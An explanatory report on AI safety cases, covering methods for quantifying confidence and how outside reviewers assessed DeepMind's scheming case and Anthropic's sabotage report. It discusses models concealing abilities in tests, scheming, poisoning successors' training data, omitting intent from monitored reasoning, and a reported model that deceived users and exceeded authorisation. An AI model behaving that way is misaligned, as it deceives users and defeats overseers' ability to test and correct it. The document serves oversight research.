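Suppose C is the claim that a model cannot carry out a certain attack, and E is the model's failure in the exercises. If an incapable model would fail 95 per cent of the time and a capable one 5 per cent, the weight is 1.28, using logarithms to base 10. If a capable model would usually hide its ability and so fail 90 per cent of the time, the weight is only 0.02. The test result is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the assessor's beliefs about whether a capable model would hide its ability.

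Another measure, log [P(C | E) / P(C)], compares confidence in the claim before and after seeing the evidence. It guards against crediting the evidence with confidence that the assessor already had. If the evidence raises an expert's confidence from 50 to 90 per cent, it has a weight of 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". They set no general threshold for sufficient weight, as Barrett and colleagues point out, so somebody has to choose one for each case.

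While a defeater is unresolved, the claim it attacks counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. The developer can refute the defeater, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt after showing that the risk is negligible. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to see how a developer could show this for novel cyberattacks. The template relies on monitoring for these. If a doubt about the monitoring remains, the developer has to estimate the risk from attacks that the monitoring might miss and that nobody can describe in advance.

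Only a case that passes these checks gets a numerical confidence, which is the probability that the top claim is true. This confidence is separate from any probability inside the claim. For example, a developer might be 95 per cent confident that a model causes a serious incident less than once in a million uses. If a decision depends on a specific failure rate, Bloomfield and Rushby advise the developer to put that rate into the claim and argue for it directly.

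### Multiplying confidence or adding doubts

Assurance 2.0 originally offered two ways to calculate confidence in a claim that depends on several components (subclaims and side-claims that must all be true).

The product method multiplies the confidence in each component:

confidence in the whole = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ.

This is correct if the components are independent, so that learning that one is false would not change anyone's confidence in the others.

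The sum-of-doubts method starts from the doubt about each component, which is 1 minus the confidence in it:

doubt about the whole ≤ d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ.

The chance that at least one component is wrong can never exceed the sum of the components' separate chances of being wrong, however they depend on one another. If the sum exceeds 1, the assessor treats it as 1. Adding the doubts therefore does not assume independence, although Barrett and colleagues write that it does. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the sum as the more conservative calculation, which applies when claims are correlated.

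Barrett and colleagues tried both methods on a small, hypothetical piece of the cyber case. Its main claim was that the developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This rested on three subclaims: monitoring would detect the attack within one day, staff would revise the safety case within five more days, and the company would shut the model down within one day after that. Counting side-claims, the fragment had seven components, which the researchers gave illustrative confidences of 0.6, 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8. Multiplying these gives a confidence of 0.17. The doubts add up to 1.5, which is more than 1, so the sum-of-doubts method gives a minimum confidence of zero.

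They then worked out how confident the developer would need to be in each component to have 95 per cent confidence in the fragment. If all seven components are equally certain, each needs about 99.3 per cent. Multiplying the seven confidences gives 0.993⁷, or about 95.2 per cent. Adding the seven doubts of 0.007 gives 0.049, which leaves at least 95.1 per cent. The two methods nearly agree when the doubts are this small.

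A complete safety case is much larger. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) mentions an industrial case with about 500 nodes, although not every node would need its own probability. The table extends the calculation.

| Components | Product, if each is 99.3% certain | Lower limit from the sum of doubts | Certainty each needs for a product of 95% |
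|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95.2% | 95.1% | 99.27% |
| 50 | 70% | 65% | 99.90% |
| 100 | 50% | 30% | 99.95% |
| 500 | 3% | 0% | 99.99% |

Few experts could defend a probability of 99.99 per cent for anything about a large neural network, let alone 500 such probabilities.

The true figure may be higher than the one in the table, because components can be right or wrong together. If 100 components all depend only on one underlying fact, the whole argument is as certain as that fact, which is 99.3 per cent. An assessor who knows nothing about how the components depend on each other can say only that confidence in the whole lies between 30 and 99.3 per cent.

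The calculation in Barrett and colleagues' fragment is pessimistic for another reason. It requires each of the three steps to meet its own deadline, but the claim concerns only the total of seven days. If monitoring takes two days and the revision takes three, the developer can still shut the model down in time.

Both methods can also give a better argument a lower score, because a developer who replaces one vague claim with five precise ones adds new doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby allowed assessors to correct for this by hand, but Barrett and colleagues object that such corrections are subjective and make assessments harder to compare.

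By 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommended either method for general use. They had found that calculated confidence in the top claim was always very low and hardly depended on the shape of the argument. Their newer approach uses different formulas depending on why a claim has several subclaims.

### Separate lines of argument

A developer can support a claim with two different lines of argument. Safety engineers call this a multi-legged argument and each line a leg. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is the claim that a program contains no unreachable code, which a developer might support by testing the program and also by analysing its code without running it. Each leg removes some of the concerns about the claim, and a concern survives only if both legs miss it. If the legs are independent, the assessor multiplies the doubts:

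doubt about the whole = d₁ × d₂.

If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and analysis gives 90 per cent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so overall confidence is 99.5 per cent.

Shared assumptions can remove most of this benefit. Take two legs that each fail with probability 0.1. If they are independent, both fail with probability 0.01. Now suppose that both rely on one assumption, which is false with probability 0.05, and that both fail if it is false. For each leg to fail with probability 0.1 overall, it must fail for its own reasons with probability 0.0526 when the assumption is true, since 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526 = 0.1. The probability that both fail is then

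0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053.

This is more than five times the figure for independent legs. A third leg that makes the same assumption would reduce the probability only to 0.0501, and no number of further legs could bring it below 0.05. With two legs, halving the chance that the assumption is false would reduce the probability to about 0.028. In this example, the developer gains far more by checking the assumption than by adding another leg.

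The evidence for an inability argument could easily share a weakness. A developer might test a model on automated exercises and also run a trial in which volunteers attempt an attack with its help. The tests differ, but both could mislead if the model holds back its abilities or the testers fail to draw them out. Evidence about the model's training or internal workings might add more, provided it doesn't also assume that the tests showed the model's full abilities.

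Dependence can therefore increase confidence in an argument that needs every component to be true, because fewer things can go wrong separately, but in an argument with several legs it reduces the protection that one leg gives against the failure of another. When assessors do not know how strongly two legs depend on each other, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest calculating the result under different assumptions. If two legs each give 49 per cent confidence, the independence formula gives 74 per cent, but the true figure could be anywhere from 49 to 98 per cent.

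Littlewood and Wright studied this problem in 2007 with a probabilistic model of an idealised safety system. One leg of the argument came from testing and the other from verification, which checks the software against its specification. In one plausible example, the second leg reduced the remaining doubt by two thirds. They also found that a second leg could lower confidence in the claim even when all its evidence was favourable.

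In an invented example, a model has passed one safety test by failing to carry out an attack, and the developer runs a second test. The assessor considers three possibilities.

| Possibility | Probability after the first test | Chance of a clean second test | Probability after a clean second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability | 90% | 80% | 88.9% |
| It has the ability and hides it | 8% | 100% | 9.9% |
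| It has the ability, and the first test missed it | 2% | 50% | 1.2% |

A model that lacks the ability has only an 80 per cent chance of a clean result because the scoring software sometimes raises a false alarm. A model that hides its ability avoids these false alarms too. The clean result lowers the probability of a simple oversight in the first test but raises the probability of concealment by more, so confidence in the claim falls slightly. Multiplying the doubts from the two tests would have shown a large increase in confidence.

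### Calculations that give implausible answers

In 2017 Graydon and Holloway examined 12 published proposals for calculating confidence in a safety case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 paper, five used Bayesian networks, in which an analyst specifies how the probability of each claim depends on the claims below it. Another five used Dempster–Shafer theory or similar methods, which keep uncertainty about a claim separate from disbelief in it. The other two used different techniques. Graydon and Holloway altered the proposers' worked examples and showed that all 12 proposals could give implausible results.

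Barrett and colleagues add that the people who proposed the methods had usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them in controlled experiments or on historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before anyone recommends using them to help justify putting a critical system into service.

Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that the methods failed because they used a single calculation both to measure confidence in the argument and to detect whether the argument made sense, which is a job for logic. They say their 2025 method avoids Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples, partly because assessors check the logic first.

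Bloomfield and Rushby's own examples also give odd results when altered in the same way. In one, a developer divides an argument among hazard 1, hazard 2 and everything else, which carry 60, 30 and 10 per cent of the risk. Confidence in the three parts is 90, 95 and 80 per cent, so the weighted average is 90.5 per cent. If confidence in the last part falls to zero, the average is still 82.5 per cent. That may be a fair estimate of how much of the risk the developer has dealt with, but it cannot be the probability that all of it has been dealt with, which is now zero. Bloomfield and Rushby can reply that an assessor would already have rejected this argument because one subclaim has no support. The reply is weaker if confidence in that part is 40 per cent and the assessor has to decide whether this counts as support.

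The example with two legs has a different problem. After reaching 99.5 per cent for the legs combined, Bloomfield and Rushby suppose that the assessor is only 90 per cent confident in the side-claim that testing and code analysis are diverse and independent. They multiply the two figures and get about 89.5 per cent. Testing alone gave 95 per cent, so adding the second leg has apparently made the claim less credible. Unlike in the concealment example, there is no reason for the fall, because the developer still has the testing leg if the two turn out not to be independent. A calculation that allows for this gives at least 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99 per cent.

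Some users of the methods defend them on more modest grounds. In their earlier work, Bloomfield and Rushby thought the absolute figures meant little and recommended using them to compare arguments or to decide where more work was needed. Barrett and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but thought the attempt could improve a safety case. In their fragment, the lowest confidence was 0.6, for the evidence that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day. Raising it to 1 would lift the result from 0.17 to 0.29, more than raising any other component would.

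This defence is reasonable, but the benefit comes mostly from asking for the probabilities rather than combining them. When the confidences in all the components are multiplied together, raising the lowest one always offers the largest possible gain, so an assessor could find it by reading the list. The calculation is more informative when some claims have several legs, because a weak leg may then matter very little.

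Avoiding numbers has its own risks. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people planning the Bay of Pigs invasion interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and that this confusion contributed to the invasion's failure. Before the Challenger disaster, which they also cite, managers relied on numerical risk estimates even though engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's seals in cold weather. A developer is less likely to make either mistake if they report a range and the assumptions about dependence that produced it.

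### Which doubts to investigate first

A complete case under Assurance 2.0 has no unresolved defeaters, so the order in which a team investigates them affects only how soon it finds a serious problem and how much work it wastes. Barrett and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing the order:

1. Start with doubts about the logic of the argument, such as a challenge to one of its reasoning steps.
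2. Then take those that would require the largest changes to the system or the argument if they proved correct. Such changes could make other work useless.
3. Rank the rest by a score.

The score is

(probability + impact) / effort,

with each term on a scale from 0 to 1. The team can also give each term a weight. Probability is the chance that the doubt is correct, and impact is how much confidence in the top claim would rise if the team refuted it. Calculating the impact this way assumes that refuting a doubt increases confidence. Safety engineers disagree about this, and some think that it should only restore the confidence they had before anyone raised the doubt.

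The researchers compared two doubts about their seven-day claim. One was that new kinds of attack had gone unnoticed for weeks in the past, and the other was that managers under commercial pressure might not follow the shutdown procedure. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Doubt | Probability | Impact | Effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks may go unnoticed | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
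| Managers may not shut the model down | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

By this formula, the team should investigate the monitoring first. But because the formula adds probability to impact, and the impacts are so small, impact hardly affects the ranking. The doubt about monitoring would still score 1.25 and come first if it had no impact at all. Barrett and colleagues notice the difference in scale and advise teams to check how much the ranking depends on the weights. The formula also combines the probability that a doubt is correct with the impact of refuting it, and changing the weights doesn't fix this mismatch. A better score would estimate what the team would gain from each outcome and weight each gain by its probability.

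The score also treats doubts as independent, but one experiment may resolve several of them, or a change made in response to one may make another irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues leave these cases for further work. Until someone has tested a better formula, the first two steps of the procedure are probably more useful than the third, because a team can follow them without any probabilities.

### What practitioners do

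Diemert and colleagues asked 19 people who had worked on real safety cases or similar documents how they gained confidence in a case. The interviewees had an average of 16 years' experience in this kind of work, in industries including cars, aviation, defence, rail and nuclear power.

All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent reviewers, 12 had used defeaters, and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a numerical method on a real system. Thirteen had a negative opinion of numerical methods, one had a positive opinion, and the rest had no opinion or gave unclear answers.

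Some critics doubted that experts could turn what they knew about a process into reliable numbers. Others expected to have trouble defending a figure such as 86 per cent to a regulator. Some argued that "a number with no basis in reality is worse than no number", because people who trust calculations elsewhere in engineering may trust this one too. Producing the numbers is also a lot of work. One Dempster–Shafer method needs four numbers for each claim at the bottom of the argument and three for each claim above, so a case with 500 nodes would need between 1,500 and 2,000.

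The one supporter had used Bayesian methods and found that experts gave more useful answers when they started with an arbitrary estimate and corrected it. Starting this way may make the task easier, but the first figure could also influence the answer, which is why Delphi and IDEA begin with private estimates.

Most of the critics had no practical experience of the methods. Of the 13 participants who knew about numerical methods but had not used them on a real system, 11 had a negative opinion. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why engineers avoid these methods than of whether the methods work. The researchers recruited participants through their own professional networks and warn that the sample may not represent the field. The industries listed did not include the development of large AI models, and developers there might have different priorities.

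The participants' usual methods have weaknesses too. One thought that engineers put too much trust in peer review. Another described an organisation that had written safety cases for several versions of a product before it first searched for defeaters. It then found about 25 problems it had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. A numerical assessment of the earlier cases would have left out those problems, because a calculation can include only the doubts that somebody has listed.

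*Certus* (Diemert and Weber, 2025), a later paper by two of the study's three authors, proposes a compromise. Assessors describe their confidence in ordinary, deliberately vague terms. A program represents these terms as ranges with blurred edges and combines them using rules that the assessors can read. Assessors therefore don't have to make a false choice between 0.82 and 0.87. Someone still has to write the rules and decide how the claims depend on one another.

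Participants who used defeaters also said that they did not know when to stop looking for more. In *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, Bloomfield (2025) tried a speculative way to estimate the total number. He asked two language models for doubts about the same project and compared their lists, much as a biologist estimates a fish population from two catches. The estimate is the product of the two lists' lengths, divided by the number of doubts that appear on both. Lists of about 40 doubts each suggested a total of about 70. Bloomfield does not treat the figure as meaningful, and he notes that the models' training data overlap. Models trained on similar text are likely to produce similar doubts, which increases the number shared and makes the estimate too low.

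## What can outside and community review add?

A developer can ask other people to look for doubts that nobody on its staff has thought of. The reviewer may be a challenger inside the company, an outside assessor the company appoints, a regulator, or anyone in the research community who reads what the company publishes. The faults each reviewer can find depend largely on what they can see.

### Four kinds of reviewer

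An internal challenger works for the developer but did not write the safety case, and has the job of finding fault with it. The challenger can often read training records and question the engineers who ran the tests, which helps to catch factual errors, such as a wrong description of a model's training. But the challenger has the same employer as the authors and has probably absorbed many of their assumptions.

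An appointed assessor sees only what the agreement with the developer allows. Someone who has examined several companies may notice a gap that insiders have stopped seeing. But outsiders don't always know what to ask for, and the developer may refuse their requests.

A regulator can demand records, inspect premises and withhold permission without the developer's consent, which makes it the best placed of the four to check that a company followed its own procedures. The UK's AISI has the technical staff for such work but tests models by agreement with their developers, so it could not delay the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as a regulator could have. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), OpenAI said that it had fixed a problem with the model's safeguards and that its own external testers had confirmed the fix, but AISI could not properly test the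 final version.

The research community sees only what the developer publishes, so it can't discover, for example, that a supposedly isolated test machine has an internet connection. But it can find undefined terms, missing steps, overlooked hazards and citations that don't support the claim, and its members include people the developer would never think of hiring.

### Faults that a reader can find

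Feakins and colleagues noticed that the claim about novel attacks in Goemans and colleagues' cyber template has evidence but no argument. Any careful reader could have found this gap without access to a model, using only the published template and the conventions of its notation.

The seven-day claim that Barrett, Fox and colleagues assessed in 2025 provides part of the missing argument, but it does not establish how much damage an attack could do in seven days.

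Feakins and colleagues also traced a recommendation through the literature. An influential paper on safety cases for AI briefly suggested that reviewers read a "risk case" alongside the safety case, and the International AI Safety Report later cited the suggestion. Feakins and colleagues point out that the Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. The ministry's decision doesn't prove that risk cases are a bad idea for AI. But a reader who found the advice in both documents might have mistaken it for two independent opinions, when the report had got it from the paper.

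### A review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that dealt with scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and its circumstances. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

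*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of six examined that safety case. The team spent roughly four person-months in total, with each member working about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the top claim before the project and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the team relied on published documents.

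The members first read the case separately and noted their concerns. They then made their own list of ways the model might cause harm, so that DeepMind's list would not limit them. Two of them checked every element of the argument, each taking one branch and then criticising the other's work. Finally, the team wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deploying the model.

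The team soon found the scope unclear. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", so the reviewers had to define it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from one incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or the whole of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Gmail. It was also unclear whether anyone had used the case to decide on a release or whether it was only research.

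The reviewers next challenged the claim that a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind had reasoned that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans. The reviewers gave two counter-examples. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

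The second example falls short of the reviewers' threshold of $1 billion, but the first clearly passes it. Both were accidents, but that would not be a very convincing reason for DeepMind to exclude them from a case about scheming, because a scheming model might try to slip in one harmful change that looks like an honest mistake. Ordinary controls failed to stop a mistake at CrowdStrike, so it isn't obvious that a deliberate harmful change would need extraordinary stealth.

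The reviewers also checked the two works DeepMind cited as evidence of expert consensus for its claim about situational awareness. They concluded that these works support at most a weaker claim, that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. Even if both works fully agreed with DeepMind's claim, they would be little evidence of a consensus.

From the test results, Barrett and colleagues found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weak support for the more important claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They reached the same conclusions about situational awareness. They didn't publish numerical weights because the figures would have been highly subjective and the evidence overlapped.

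Two choices made the review more severe. The team applied the standard for a deployment decision, although DeepMind may not have intended the case for that purpose. It also judged the case by Assurance 2.0, which Bloomfield, one of the paper's authors, co-created. Some of the faults it lists, such as an either-or argument, break only the rules of Assurance 2.0, but the undefined harm and the CrowdStrike example would trouble readers whatever method they follow.

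Barrett and colleagues praise DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and see its gaps as typical of the field. They report no changes by DeepMind in response, and uninvited reviewers can't require an answer, however good their criticism is.

### METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report

METR had far more access when it reviewed *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which dealt mainly with Claude Opus 4. Sabotage risk is the risk that a model acting on its own would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues describe the report as roughly similar to a safety case, except that it estimates the existing risk instead of arguing that the risk meets a target. The report considers nine routes to catastrophe, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. It also makes the general claims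 that Opus 4 is unreliable on complex tasks, cannot reliably hide its reasoning when it attempts them, and is unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a review that ran from 20 August to late October. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted draft of the report, a draft of its internal challengers' review and sample data from earlier alignment tests. METR asked the company to confirm a list of assumptions, for example that nobody had trained the model to hide an ability. METR then asked for more detail in five areas and rated each claim on the clarity of the evidence, the quality of the reasoning and its own agreement with the claim.

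One of those questions led Anthropic to find a mistake. Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intent, but this becomes less reliable if training has rewarded or punished what the model writes there, because the model may learn to leave things out. Anthropic first answered that such pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found evidence that it might not have been, and revised parts of the report. Anthropic's staff had not found the mistake before METR asked, and an outside reader could not have found it in the published text.

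METR also tried to check the company's answers against what employees knew. It asked to interview people who had not seen those answers, and Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately. METR interviewed only one person before publishing and noticed no substantial inconsistency. One interview is a very weak check. If one employee in ten knew something that contradicted the company's answers, an interview with a randomly chosen employee would have a 10 per cent chance of reaching such a person, and METR would need 22 such interviews to raise the chance to 90 per cent.

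An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The final version lists nine and three, and some of those are new. The three significant ones that remained were:

- Opus 4 might pursue bad aims without writing about them, so a clean record of its reasoning is less reassuring than Anthropic suggested.
- Opus 4 might recognise tests without any written reasoning, which would weaken the alignment tests that the argument relied on heavily.
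- Anthropic had not explained how it decided how complex a model's actions would have to be to sabotage safety research or poison training data.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, giving weight to experience with earlier models and to Opus 4's limited abilities. Those were sensible reasons in 2025, but the second weakens as models become more capable, so a later review could find the same three issues and reasonably reach a different conclusion.

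Some of the minor issues show what a specialist can add. Anthropic had counted the fact that users can easily trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as evidence that the model could not carry out complex plans. METR saw almost no connection between the two, because a capable model may also be easy to trick.

Bowman and colleagues write that working with both review teams led them to substantially revise their account of the threats and supported changes to training meant to keep the models' reasoning faithful and easy to monitor. They don't accept every criticism, and they think more time would have resolved some disagreements. The evidence for these changes is Anthropic's own account, but it is consistent with METR's record of the revisions.

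METR had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. It could not directly verify the estimates of how much more computing power had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models, and it did not think the process would work if a developer tried to game it. METR (2026) later reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. For that review, it received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions.

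### Senior reviewers with a veto

Outside assessors usually begin their review after a developer has trained the model. OpenAI proposed an earlier check in guidelines published on 29 September 2026 for training with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report by IT之家, the guidelines call for a structured safety case before each major training run. Under the guidelines, several senior managers should review the safety case, including a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each should be able to veto the run.

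A veto protects a lone dissenter better than an average does. Suppose three reviewers put the chance of a serious accident at 1, 1 and 40 per cent, because only the third knows about a fault. The average is 14 per cent, which the group might decide is acceptable. With a veto, the third reviewer can stop the run until the team deals with the fault.

A veto is useful only if the person who holds it has the relevant information. The OpenAI leaders who restarted the cybersecurity tests before the Hugging Face attack lacked vital information, so a veto would not have helped them. Senior reviewers are better prepared if somebody outside the training team has put the objections in writing and the team has had to answer them. Reviewers also need to hear from junior staff, who are more likely to have seen the problem.

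IT之家 adds that the managers in charge of a training run should be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to look for problems early, but it could also lead them to play problems down if the company penalises the accident rather than the failure to report it.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the deployment of a finished model. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

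OpenAI said in September that it had begun to implement the recommendations, and *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, also describes the company as trying to do so. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. Its safety advisory group "may" review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

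These statements show that OpenAI says it has adopted safety cases and staged reviews. They are much weaker evidence of how the reviews work, because a veto that everyone is reluctant to use looks the same on paper as one they would use. A record of runs that reviewers had stopped or changed would be more informative. The nearest public example is a release decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns in internal tests, which found that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and went beyond what they had authorised. Internal criticism can evidently affect OpenAI's decisions, although thezvi notes that Sam Altman, its chief executive, presented this as a normal product decision.

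### Assessors inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. These evaluators could watch a model develop during training and find out whether the company follows its own rules. The two companies have since made quite different arrangements.

#### Accenture at Anthropic

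Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a partnership in which Faculty, the AI business of the consulting company Accenture, will lead the work of testing models and their safeguards and assessing whether the models behave as intended. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

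Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from a pooled fund or from governments. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter with minimum conditions for an independent evaluator. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, that it should have no other significant business with them, and that its pay should not depend on its findings.

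A fixed fee can meet the last condition. But an assessor who hopes to renew a large contract still has a reason to avoid offending the client, even if no single payment depends on a finding. Accenture also makes part of its money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it benefits when they trust the models. It may well know more than a small research group about how companies use AI, which is the expertise Anthropic says it wants. But consulting experience is little evidence that its staff can detect a model that hides its abilities.

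Anthropic was also discussing a role for METR, which would use its own funds. METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's staff and investors. Reviewers who are financially independent can still share friends, colleagues and opinions with the people they assess.

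#### Four assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which all study AI models professionally. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* outlines their tasks, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes many of the terms.

| Assessor | Question | What it may inspect | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
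| Apollo Research | Could models covertly work against OpenAI, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models and training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff, over four months | Two reports, from which OpenAI may ask to remove confidential material |
| METR | How did models misbehave in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run? | Versions of the model from that run, its transcripts and monitoring records | An assessment within the agreed scope |
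| Transluce | How good are OpenAI's alignment tests after training? | Selected models, tests, results and safety case documents, over six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What do the models' internals reveal during training? | Internal models and systems | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

This is more than outside researchers could normally see. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said that assessors would get deep access to the tools and models that matter most for checking important safety claims. This access still falls well short of the "employee-like access" that Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessment team and chooses which staff they may speak to.

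The restriction on conversations matters because an assessor may not know to ask about the most useful fact. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on the approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. Someone with bad news about a manager will probably keep quiet under that rule. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, also criticised the lack of access to Slack, OpenAI's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

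Apollo can't publish something it learned in a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. This is a reasonable safeguard against rumours and silent suppression, provided readers take the refusals seriously.

thezvi identifies a larger gap, which is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. Barrett and colleagues made a similar point in one of their counter-cases against DeepMind. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, tests of the product are never enough, and a safety case also needs evidence about the organisation that made it. The Hugging Face attack followed partly from warnings that did not reach the right people, and a review of the model alone would not have revealed that.

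#### Who decides what the public learns

Developers' control over what an assessor publishes varies by agreement, even for the same assessor. Anthropic checked METR's 2025 review for confidential material and changed nothing. It also let METR comment publicly on the cuts Anthropic had made to its own report, which METR judged reasonable. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right to approve it, although METR cautions that the pilot was not designed to hold them robustly to account. But OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published about the June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

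In a pilot at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one person, who could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. They found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive material from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. OpenAI said it had fixed the faults that affected its working safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

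These arrangements may still make the systems safer, because the developer learns about the faults, but they give outsiders much less evidence. If a company can hold back unfavourable findings without anyone knowing, readers of a favourable summary can't tell whether the assessors found little wrong or the company left out some of what they found.

An assessor's competence also depends on having enough time. The investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones reports that one of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Even with full access, an assessor who has too little time will have to trust either the company or another AI model.

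The law does little to settle these questions. OpenAI links its four agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, but the accord is voluntary. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and by allowing the European Commission to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Courts can also intervene, but lawsuits such as California's against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents come after the harm.

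### When several reviewers agree

Approval by several organisations makes a safety case look more trustworthy, but it does not guarantee that the system is safe. Several organisations had approved the case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft before one caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The most likely cause was fuel reaching a hot pipe, a danger that had been part of the design for decades.

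In the Nimrod Review of 2009, the senior lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave examined the safety case for the Nimrod aircraft. BAE Systems had done most of the analysis, a project team at the Ministry of Defence was responsible for the case, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified, yet presented its work as complete. The fire hazard was among those it had not properly assessed. QinetiQ supported the work without adequately checking it, and the project team relied on both companies.

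Three organisations were involved in the Nimrod safety case, but it barely received one thorough review. Haddon-Cave found that people widely assumed the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for some 30 years. People who already believe a safety case's conclusion are likely to treat the case as paperwork, and each may assume that somebody else has read it carefully.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that a safety case contains a serious fault, and that a reviewer approves 90 per cent of sound cases and 30 per cent of faulty ones. In the last row of the table, a fifth of serious faults are invisible to all three reviewers. They miss the other faults independently, and each reviewer still misses 30 per cent overall.

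| Reviews | Chance of a serious fault |
|---|---|
| None yet | 20% |
| One approval | 7.7% |
| Three approvals from independent reviewers | 0.9% |
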